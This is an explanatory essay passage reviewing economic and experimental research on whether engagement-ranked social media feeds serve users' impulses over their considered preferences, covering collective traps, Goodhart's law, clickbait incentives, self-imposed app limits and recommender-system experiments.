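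Clegg has since left the company, but he was still defending a record that was partly his own when he promoted his book *How to Save the Internet* in September 2025. He argued that the charges against social media, including that its algorithms manipulate people, were overblown, according to Intelligence Squared's *Nick Clegg on Meta, AI and the Battle for Big Tech*.

A long enough experiment could separate these views. A platform could give a random half of its users a feature that keeps people up later than they intended, and track both groups for two years. If people adapt as Doctorow expects, their use would jump and then gradually fall back. If regret drives people away, use would jump, but users with the feature would then start leaving faster than those without it. If the critics are right, use and revenue would stay up even though users kept regretting how late they stayed up.

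### What it costs to leave

Closing an account takes some persistence. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, found that Instagram puts the delete option inside a separate accounts menu and keeps offering milder choices, such as deactivation, to people who came to delete. The study classes this as a dark pattern, an interface designed to push users into choices they would not otherwise make. One participant went straight to the right page, while another went back and forth through the menus and considered deactivating before continuing. TikTok's deletion route was short. These obstacles are too minor to explain why hundreds of millions of people stay.

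The simplest explanation for why users stay is that they like the product. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, asking for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a platform for a month. Respondents were told that some of them would really get an offer based on their answers. This gave them a reason to be honest, because naming too high a price could mean missing a payment they would have been happy with. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Users' own connections accounted for only 8.1% of the value on X and 23.7% on Facebook, which suggests that particular friends matter less to the attraction than Doctorow implies.

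But someone who wants $101 to quit Facebook may want it because everyone else will still be there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three different conditions. These are the averages for current users:

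| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits, and the researchers ask the other participants at the university to quit too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone's accounts switched off, their own included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, and explain it with a short equation:

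value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being a non-user while others use it

By their own valuation, average TikTok users are $24 worse off than if the app didn't exist, but they would be $79 worse off if they were the only ones without it. They keep using it because that leaves them $55 better off than quitting alone. For Instagram, the cost of being left out is $53. These figures are rough, because even if all the participants at a university quit, the rest of the world would still be online.

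The students put a large positive value on map apps, even when everyone would lose them together, so they didn't simply dislike technology. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students who wanted TikTok or Instagram gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of those asked about TikTok and 76% of those asked about Instagram. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

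The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. Students are also not typical users. When the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for a joint four-week shutdown on campus. On Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, more than the share who would have paid for a shutdown. The shutdown would also go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. However, Bursztyn and colleagues report that students who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the apps, so doubts about whether it would happen probably made the trap look smaller.

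People can be trapped in this way without being manipulated or lacking self-control. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (2026) describes theoretical work in which people who dislike a platform eventually join because staying away harms their social lives too much, as with a party that nobody wants to attend but everyone feels obliged to. The students' answers therefore don't show that TikTok steers anyone's impulses, but they do show that people who stay may still wish the product didn't exist, which makes the claim that unhappy users will leave much less reassuring.

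Bursztyn and colleagues also describe a way of making money that neither Doctorow nor Clegg considers, in which a company gains users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their example is Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone. A social media app could do something similar with alerts about what a user's friends are posting. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user's only defence against an addictive platform is to stay away, and such alerts would make that harder.

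## The case that a faulty measure, not a manipulator, does the harm

Critics and companies argue mostly about whether a firm that earns money from attention has good reason to exploit its users. A third view holds that much of the harm would occur even without a motive to exploit them. On this view, a platform tries to give people what they want but infers this from what they do, and so mistakes their impulses for their preferences.

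Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl out of reach. The host means well in either case. Likewise, the platform in the paper's mathematical model cares only about its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay.

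Kleinberg et al. (2024), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart pantry" that watches what its owner eats and restocks itself. The maker sells it like any other appliance, so the maker gains nothing from extra snacking. The pantry could still keep ordering the biscuits that its owner is trying to give up. Engineers might not notice, because they usually check accuracy, and the pantry would predict the owner's eating very accurately. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise argue that the problem "is not technological". Software that learns from behaviour will miss people's preferences whenever psychological biases drive the behaviour.

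If this is right, switching from advertising to subscriptions would not solve the problem by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed purely for the user's benefit would have to favour whatever held the user's attention, unless it had other information.

### Reading wants from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what people prefer by looking at what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Its appeal is that nobody can observe a preference directly, and people have to give something up when they make a choice but not when they answer a questionnaire. A company relies on the same idea when it judges an A/B test by which version people used more.

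The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a dinner guest might decline the last slice of cake but take a slice when two are left. The guest picks nothing over cake and then cake over nothing, which looks contradictory unless you know that it is rude to take the last slice. A platform's log lacks this kind of context, so when it records forty videos watched in one evening, the viewer may have been enjoying them or may have been too tired to stop.

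Sen also questioned the word "reveal". As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains, behaviour can reveal a preference only if there is a state of mind behind it, and even then the behaviour may serve a hidden purpose rather than express that state. Social media users do sometimes act for such purposes. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided something to influence what other people saw.

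Defenders of revealed preference reply that its modern version never denied that people have motives. Hédoin (2016) finds that this answers part of Sen's critique but not all of it. The reply doesn't help a platform much. A description of what people tend to choose is enough to predict the next click, but a company that says its feed shows people what they find meaningful is making a claim about their welfare.

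Another objection is that doubting people's choices invites someone else to overrule them. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, makes this complaint about Sen's work on how oppressive conditions shape what people say they value. It applies to feeds too, since an engineer who decides that users don't "really" want gossip may just dislike gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this problem by judging the feed against the user's own long-run wishes. But they must still assume that a person's reflective side is right whenever it disagrees with the impulsive one, and some people would dispute that about their own lives.

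### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The usual paraphrase is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

If people are generally glad to have watched the videos they finish, watch time would be a fair guide to satisfaction in a random sample of videos. But when software searches millions of videos for the ones with the longest watch times, it will find some that are excellent and others that hold viewers by promising an answer and withholding it until the last ten seconds. Videos that withhold the answer may be rare overall but common among those the software selects, because it selects for anything that lengthens viewing.

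Sen's objection applies even to a company that only studies its log, while Goodhart's law applies once the company acts on the log. The law implies that a measure can pass every check beforehand and still go wrong because of how the company uses it.

Neither argument alone supports the steering claim, because a measure with random errors wouldn't steer users in any particular direction. The third view holds only if the errors favour impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they do, because fast, emotional reactions make up a disproportionate share of the data.

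### A user with two minds

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a longer session can be worse for the user. Someone opens an app to see one item, which is worth +3 to them after allowing for the time it takes. Each later item is worth −0.5, because they would rather be doing something else. After each item, they continue to the next on impulse with probability p and otherwise stop.

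The average number of items is 1/(1 − p), and all but the first cost 0.5 each.

| Chance that impulse continues the session (p) | Average items seen | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.86 (6/7) | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 |

A company that measured only session length would see each row as an improvement on the one above. At p = 0.9, the user sees ten items, loses 1.5, and would be better off never opening the app.

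The full model of Kleinberg and colleagues works in the same way but lets the user want more than one item. It divides the user into an impulsive decision-maker, "system 1", and a deliberate one, "system 2", and describes the content and the user's alternatives with four quantities:

- The value, v, is the average benefit of an item that the deliberate self still wants.
- The span, q, is the chance after each item that the deliberate self wants another.
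- The moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could gain in the same time by doing something else.

If an item appeals to the user's impulses, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the deliberate self takes over and decides whether to leave, knowing that impulse may regain control later. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all.

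A visit therefore has two phases. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items, the deliberate self is getting what it came for and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but impulse may hold the user for a further p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. Adding the phases together gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected gain is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The illustration above is the case where q = 0, W = 0.5 and v = 3.5, except that a user with the foresight the model assumes would never reach the last row.

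### When more engagement means less value

Under these formulas, sessions of the same length can leave people with very different gains. With v at 3.5 and W at 0.5, a company could see an average session of four items on either of two feeds. On the first, people want more three times out of four and impulse plays no part (q = 0.75, p = 0), so they gain 12. On the second, they want only one item and impulse keeps them there for the rest (q = 0, p = 0.75), so they gain 1.5.

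Suppose a company can change only how moreish its content is, and keeps every change that raises engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it will end up at the point where the user gains nothing, which is seven items in the illustration. Every test up to that point shows engagement rising. If the company goes one step further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero, with no warning in the session data. The researchers see this in people who suddenly delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

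But moreishness can be good for users, because they may also enjoy gripping content more. Suppose that in the illustration the value of the wanted item rises with moreishness, so that v = 3.5 + 2p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where they see two items and gain 3.5, compared with 3 if there were no moreishness. A company that maximises engagement raises p to about 0.91, where the user sees between ten and eleven items and again gains nothing. Engagement and welfare rise together until p = 0.5, after which welfare falls while engagement keeps rising, and the session data look the same throughout.

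Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from what is best for the user, the engaging content must be more moreish, have a longer span but a lower value, or both. The second case can occur even if impulse plays no part. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. A clear video solves the problem in a few minutes, while a series of confusing ones takes much longer and looks like a success in the data. The person watching the confusing series acts deliberately throughout, so this harm falls outside the steering claim, although it comes from the same faulty measure.

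Engagement is a good guide to what users value when no content is very moreish and every item has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this kind of content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and the other kind to junk food. Which kind a platform mostly carries is an empirical question, and the answer may differ within one site, for example between science videos and celebrity gossip.

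There is some evidence that ranking by behaviour can serve people well. In its review of earlier work, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial gains in consumer surplus over a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists normally estimate consumer surplus from what people choose, so the result is stronger evidence that shoppers found things they were willing to buy than that they were later glad they had bought them.

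Moreishness depends on design as well as content. Autoplay raises it by removing a moment when the user might have decided to stop. Showing a menu of thumbnails restores that moment but gives the user more chances to click on impulse. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a menu of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement tends to produce longer menus than would be best for the user, though they also construct a case where it produces shorter ones.

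Like Ichihashi and Kim's model, this one assumes that users foresee the pull of a service. Someone who underestimated it would keep coming back at p = 0.9 and lose 1.5 each time. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overuse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) similarly divides the user into a deliberate self, which decides whether to engage, and an impulsive self, which decides for how long. It examines how far ahead users must look to align the algorithm with their interests.

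### Creators who learn to win the measure

Goodhart's law predicts further trouble once creators of posts and videos know what the software rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a contest. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a piece of content and how many tricks to use, such as a misleading headline or a provocative tone. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort, but they leave the user worse off, whereas quality benefits the user. The platform then shows each user the most engaging item they will tolerate.

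In one version of the model,

value to the user = quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance) + baseline

engagement = quality + tricks

where the baseline is what a post is worth if its creator makes no effort. Suppose that the baseline and the user's tolerance are both 1, and that tricks cost nothing. Ana writes a post with a quality of 0.5 and no tricks. It is worth 1.5 to the user and scores 0.5 for engagement. Ben writes one of equal quality and adds 1.5 units of tricks. His is worth nothing to the user, who is only just willing to read it, but it scores 2, so the platform shows Ben's. Ana has to copy him or lose her audience.

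If the platform picked posts at random instead, neither creator would gain from tricks or from quality, so both would post something effortless, worth 1 to the user. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike and the baseline is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than picking at random.

That result depends heavily on effortless posts being worth reading, which is plausible for a friend's holiday photograph but much less so for a documentary. If effortless posts have zero or negative value, users gain nothing under either system. When users differ in how much they tolerate, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice. Immorlica and colleagues construct examples of both outcomes with two kinds of user, in a version of the model about watch time.

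The model also predicts that better content will carry more tricks, because people put up with a silly headline if the article is good. To test this, Immorlica and colleagues used data from a Twitter experiment in which 1,730 people answered questions about posts in their feeds. They took a post's number of likes as a sign of quality and the author's apparent anger as a sign of tricks. The two had a weak positive correlation, 0.131 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.086 in the chronological one. But likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement. Anger may attract likes whether or not the post is good, and that alone could produce the correlation.

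Another of their results bears on X's decision to publish its ranking code. If users are alike, making tricks harder can lower the quality of what people see, because creators still need the tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Keeping the formula secret makes tricks harder, since creators have to work it out, so Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing it may help. It may not help enough if users vary widely, because each creator then aims at one small group and has little reason to put effort into quality, even if tricks take no effort.

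In that situation, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, which hurts the company as well as its users. This looks more like a mistake than a plan. The effect does not occur when users are all alike. Platforms also usually can't observe quality directly, so switching to ranking by quality is harder than it looks in theory.

Some creators try to bypass people's judgement, since a person who writes a misleading headline knows that it misleads. The third view can hold that the platform has no such intention, but the platform still decides which headlines succeed.

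### When the company knows

Critics can accept all of this analysis and still argue that a company is responsible if it learns that its measure is faulty and chooses to keep it because it is profitable.

The model supports their case because it shows how a company could find out whether people stay on impulse or because they value the content. The company could ask people after a session how they felt about the time they had spent. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. Another warning sign is a change that lengthens sessions while fewer people visit. The company could also insert a suggested break. People who still want more will carry on, while those staying only on impulse will tend to leave. If switching on autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably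 more moreish.

Suppose a company earns one cent per item and learns from such tests that its users are in the fourth row of the table, seeing seven items and gaining nothing. A company that cares only about its users will try to move to the first row, reducing its revenue per visit from seven cents to one, while a company that cares only about revenue will stay roughly where it is. Only these responses reveal the companies' different intentions, because before the tests both could have arrived at the same feed by maximising the same number, and their users would have had the same experience.

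Companies may keep engagement as the measure for reasons other than greed. They have far more clicks than survey answers, so they can't simply rank every post by what users say they value. The charge of greed is fair when a company knew about the harm, had a workable alternative and rejected it to protect revenue.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that platforms seemed increasingly to realise that engagement "doesn't quite lead to a product users are actually happy with", and pointed to companies' experiments with time limits and satisfaction surveys. That makes ignorance a weaker defence for the industry in general, though internal records would be needed to show what a particular company knew. They also say that their approach is essential even for people who blame profit for much of the problem, because regulators need to know which practices cause the harm before they can restrict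 them. Both explanations may apply to the same company, which may adopt a faulty measure by mistake and keep it because it makes money.

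## Whether engagement ranking serves impulses that users would disown

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement can keep rising until users gain nothing from a visit, and the session data don't show this. To find out whether real platforms have this problem, researchers need evidence of what users want that doesn't come from their clicks. They have asked people about individual posts and offered them ways to restrict their own use in advance. Both methods are meant to detect when people act on desires they would rather not have. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes this as a failure to follow their second-order desires.

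### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, researchers working independently of Twitter compared two versions of the feed for 806 American users. One consisted of the ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking put at the top, and the other of the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts from both in random order. For each one, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of answers. (Immorlica and colleagues later used these data to test their model of clickbait.)

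Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts it chose lower than the chronological political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a post from the algorithm above a chronological one about 52 times in 100 overall, and about 45 times in 100 when both were political. The overall improvement must have come from non-political posts or from a different mix of political and non-political posts.

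The political posts that the algorithm chose were also angrier. Readers judged that 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political posts in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers came away thinking worse of their political opponents, although the algorithm raised those opponents' share of the political posts from 11% to 16%.

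For politics, this evidence supports the middle version of the steering claim. The feed ranked by engagement contained more political content that readers said they didn't want than the feed ranked by time, but slightly less unwanted content overall. Critics who think engagement ranking mostly shows people content they regret have to explain the overall result. Defenders have to explain why Twitter's algorithm greatly affects how long people stay when users barely preferred what it showed them. Better posts alone seem unlikely to account for the extra time. Some of it may have an innocent cause, though, because a ranked feed doesn't run out when a user's friends aren't posting.

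The survey covered only the top ten posts in each feed, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Americans overall. It also recorded reactions to single posts, and those reactions may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which followed people for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. However, the comparison with a chronological feed may understate the effect of engagement ranking. If users have learned that anger gets attention, they will write angrier posts, which also appear in the chronological feed.

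### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the same 20 or so posts, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was bound to score well on stated preferences because the researchers used those preferences to build it, but they could still learn from how its content differed. Compared with the engagement feed, it expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility. If people had wanted the angry posts on reflection, more of those posts would have been in the third feed.

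But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing posts by the reader's opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Readers disowned those attacks but endorsed anger they agreed with, so attacks on the other side stayed. A platform that strictly followed users' considered preferences might therefore please them more while showing them fewer opposing views.

Users could answer only yes, no or "indifferent" about each post, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed satisfied users' stated preferences just as well and contained far less divisive material. A real platform, with thousands of posts to choose from, would have even more room for such choices. But it wouldn't have users' answers about each post, so the researchers don't suggest giving up engagement data.

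### Paying people to stop, and letting them limit themselves

A person can like every post in a feed and still stay an hour longer than intended. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this overuse in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In spring 2020, they used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The advertisements didn't mention phones or social media, so people who were unhappy with their use had no special reason to apply. An app on each phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these.

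The researchers wanted to separate habit from self-control problems. A habit means that using something today makes a person use more of it later. A self-control problem means that a person uses more now than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who plays the piano every evening and is glad of it has a habit but not a self-control problem.

To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their app use, for three weeks. Those participants cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, as one would expect if app use is habitual.

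The payments can't show a self-control problem, because people who are happy with their use will also cut it for money. To test for one, the researchers gave a separately chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the user reached its limit. Some participants could extend a limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all.

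Nobody paid participants to use this tool, but 89% set a limit tight enough to affect their normal use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. A person who expects to spend exactly as long on Instagram as they would like gains nothing from such a limit. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. When offered money to give up the tool for three weeks, participants wanted $4.20 on average.

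### How 24 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is about twice the 16% that the limits removed, because it also counts use from habits that overuse creates.

The calculation starts from the first three weeks of the limits, when they cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed the whole self-control problem in those weeks. They estimate the strength of habit from the payments. A cut of 56 minutes led to a cut of 19 minutes in the next three-week period, so about 0.34 of each minute cut carried over. By the same reasoning, the figures for the following period imply that a further 0.10 carried over directly from the original cut, and that the carry-over shrinks by about 70% each period. The total, 0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 and so on, is about 0.49.

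An extra minute of daily use, kept up for long enough, therefore creates a habit worth another 0.49 of a minute. That extra use strengthens the habit in turn, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

Forty-eight minutes is 31% of 153.

The 24-minute reduction was measured directly in a randomised experiment, but the doubling depends on a model that assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes in the last week. This counts against the model, because the effect should have grown if using the apps less weakens the habit. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave estimates above 31%, as did adjusting the sample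 to better match the adult population. The 31% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect, but the reduction measured in the experiment was about half that size.

People also differ widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief by the same researchers, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount.

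The unwanted time also did little measurable damage on average. Allcott and colleagues value the loss at about 22 cents per person per day. The figure is low because much of the time was worth little to people either way, as participants showed by giving up 39% of it for $2.50 an hour. Those who were paid reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness, anxiety and depression didn't clearly change. The study measured these effects over a few weeks, and the researchers don't know how they would build up over years.

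Participants mostly predicted their overuse. Those with neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They resemble the far-sighted users in Ichihashi and Kim's model more than people who don't foresee how much time an app will take up. Most of them already know about the pull of social media, so warning people about it may not help much.

### What the limits reveal about ranking

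This experiment shows that people use social media more than they would choose in advance. It doesn't show that engagement ranking is the reason, because the experiment didn't change anyone's feed. Web browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes. People may also stay too long because of notifications, messages from friends or a dull job.

The participants most wanted to cut down on Facebook, by 22% on average. They didn't want to change their use of email, news or map apps, and they wanted slightly more music and podcasts. This fits the idea that something about feeds makes people overuse them. But messaging was also among the things they most wanted to cut, even though messaging apps mainly deliver what a user's friends send.

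The experiment also took place before short videos spread to most of the large platforms, and it included only adults. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a distinction that could help fill the gap. People enjoy some features enough to want to allow themselves more time with them in future, while other features make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds raise engagement, but a platform could tell them apart by randomly assigning users different versions of a feature, such as autoplay on or off, and offering everyone the same tool for setting limits. If the people with autoplay set tighter limits, they would be disowning at least part of the time it added.

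### Addiction or habit

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem. Clinicians use it for a more serious cluster of symptoms, including cravings, withdrawal and continuing despite harm. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think many people who call themselves addicted to Instagram have only a habit. According to Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), they studied 1,204 American adults, including a roughly representative sample of 380 Instagram users.

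Nearly 20% of participants felt addicted, but fewer than 2.5% met the criteria for being at risk of clinical addiction, Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*. About half called themselves habitual users, ScienceBlog reports. People who felt addicted also tended to report withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life and failed attempts to cut down. These symptoms were largely unrelated to feeling habitual once Anderson and Wood controlled for feeling addicted.

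These figures are a good reason not to say that platforms have addicted a fifth of their users. They also cast some doubt on surveys of overuse. Anderson and Wood suspect that people learn from the news to call themselves addicted. If so, some people who tell researchers they use their phones too much may be repeating what they have read. The label may also do harm. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), overestimating one's addiction makes self-control harder and increases guilt.

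Even so, the results don't contradict those of Allcott and colleagues. In their sample, 41% of people often or always had at least one of the more severe symptoms, such as losing sleep over their phone or trying and failing to use it less, but each of these symptoms affected 11% on average. One symptom falls far short of a diagnosis, so a problem can be common in a mild form even if its clinical form is rare. News coverage might persuade someone to answer "too much" in a survey, but it is less likely to explain why most participants kept a limit on their apps for three months.

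People can have a habit and still be unhappy with it. In earlier research described by USC Dornsife, Anderson and Wood found that frequent posters on Facebook and Instagram come to post automatically, with little thought. Such posts are impulses, and a person can regret opening an app forty times a day without being ill. Anderson and Wood's results suggest that such a person has a better chance of stopping than the word "addict" implies.

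### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Surveys and limits measure what users want, but not how the recommender system behaves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in China that showed how one such system responded when the company tried, at least officially, to reduce engagement. For about a week in spring 2022, one of the country's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the clips were under 30 seconds long. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped doing so once a user had received one.

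Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Total use stayed higher for about six weeks after the campaign ended, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Among people who never opened the app at night, the two groups didn't differ, which suggests the boost caused the increase.

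The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole increase came from the extra 16%, each of them added night-time use equal to 93% of the average user's. People who are up at 1 a.m. already use the app more than average at that hour, so the increase relative to their own habits was smaller, but still large for one short clip in a feed that shows each user about 400 videos a day.

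Luo and colleagues think the clip mattered because it gave the recommender system data it lacked. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have watched them, so it collected little data that could have corrected the mistake. During the campaign, people watched the clips, the company's models learned from their responses, and the feeds changed.

The researchers couldn't see inside the models, so they inferred this from changes in the feeds. The share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9%, about astrology by 3.0%, about anime by 2.2% and about celebrities by 1.5%. The share about books fell by 2.4% and about current affairs by 1.8%. In general, the categories that gained most were already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

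Users became slightly more likely to watch whatever the platform recommended, in almost every category. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrities and related subjects. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, stayed the same, so users hadn't simply grown fonder of the app. There is also weaker evidence for the main explanation, which predicts that the feeds of people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content would change most. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance.

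### Two readings of the extra hours

On a favourable reading, the campaign improved the feed by making the platform better at showing people things they liked. Luo and colleagues lean towards this view, describing the change as better matching between users and content. On a less favourable reading, software that learns from engagement turned a message about going to bed into a way of keeping people awake. No one needed to intend this, which illustrates the third view's claim that a faulty measure can do harm without a manipulator.

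The favourable reading depends on the disputed assumption that people like what they watch. Both readings can also be true, since someone may enjoy anime much more than what the feed showed before and be more tired the next day from watching it. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how users felt or slept, and they call the effect on users' welfare an open question.

The less favourable reading also has a gap, because the reminders expressed the company's stated purpose rather than the users'. Someone who means to stay up until three isn't acting against their own wishes by ignoring a celebrity who tells them to go to sleep. In the experiment with limits, by contrast, participants decided for themselves how much was too much. The Chinese experiment is therefore strong evidence that engagement can rise automatically against a company's declared aim, but much weaker evidence that users regretted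 the result. The extra use was heaviest between 1 and 5 a.m., which makes regret more likely. In the American experiment, both the payments and the limits reduced the number of people who said they lost sleep because of their phones.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately design such campaigns to discover what users would watch but haven't yet seen, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the original aim of helping people to sleep.

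### Telling a better match from a stronger pull

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what users liked before the software changed their feeds. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) use simulated users, whose preferences they can look up. They first show each simulated user every item separately and record how likely the user is to click on it, counting the highest-scoring items as the user's favourites. A recommender system then learns from the users' clicks and starts choosing what to show them.

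A rise in clicks means the system has become better at identifying the user's preferences, provided the favourites keep their share of clicks. If that share falls, Zhu and colleagues call the result manipulation, whether or not anyone intended it.

In one of their examples, a simulated user chooses between ways to travel and wants a low total of time and cost. Option A takes 0.1 units of time and costs 0.8, for a total of 0.9. Option B takes 0.8 and costs 0.2, for a total of 1.0, so the user slightly prefers A. Option C takes 1.0 and costs 0.4, which is worse than B in both respects, but putting B and C together at the top of the list makes B look better. The average chance of a click on an item rises from 25.6% to 26.4%, so a company that looked only at clicks would adopt the new order, even though A's share of the clicks drops from 50% to 24%.

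Zhu and colleagues also tried this with simulated users modelled on real web searches. They compared three trained systems with two extreme strategies. One followed the users' initial preferences, and the other used exact knowledge of how the users would respond to choose the order that got the most clicks.

| How the list is ordered | Average chance of a click on an item | Favourites' share of clicks |
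|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 84% |
| By a system that scores each item separately | 20.1% | 75% |
| By a similar system, trained to put pairs of items in the right order | 20.1% | 72% |
| By a system that considers the whole list | 20.3% | 73% |
| To get the most clicks possible | 23.2% | 55% |

For every 100 items shown, the last strategy gets about 23 clicks instead of 20, but only about 13 of those clicks go to users' original favourites, instead of 16. The three trained systems are far from this extreme and differ little from one another.

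Much depends on the training data. For the results in the table, half of it came from the strategy that maximised clicks. When Zhu and colleagues increased that proportion, the trained systems generally got more clicks, and fewer of those clicks went to favourites. On a real platform, earlier models shape the logs that later models learn from, so this bias could pass from one version to the next without anyone choosing it.

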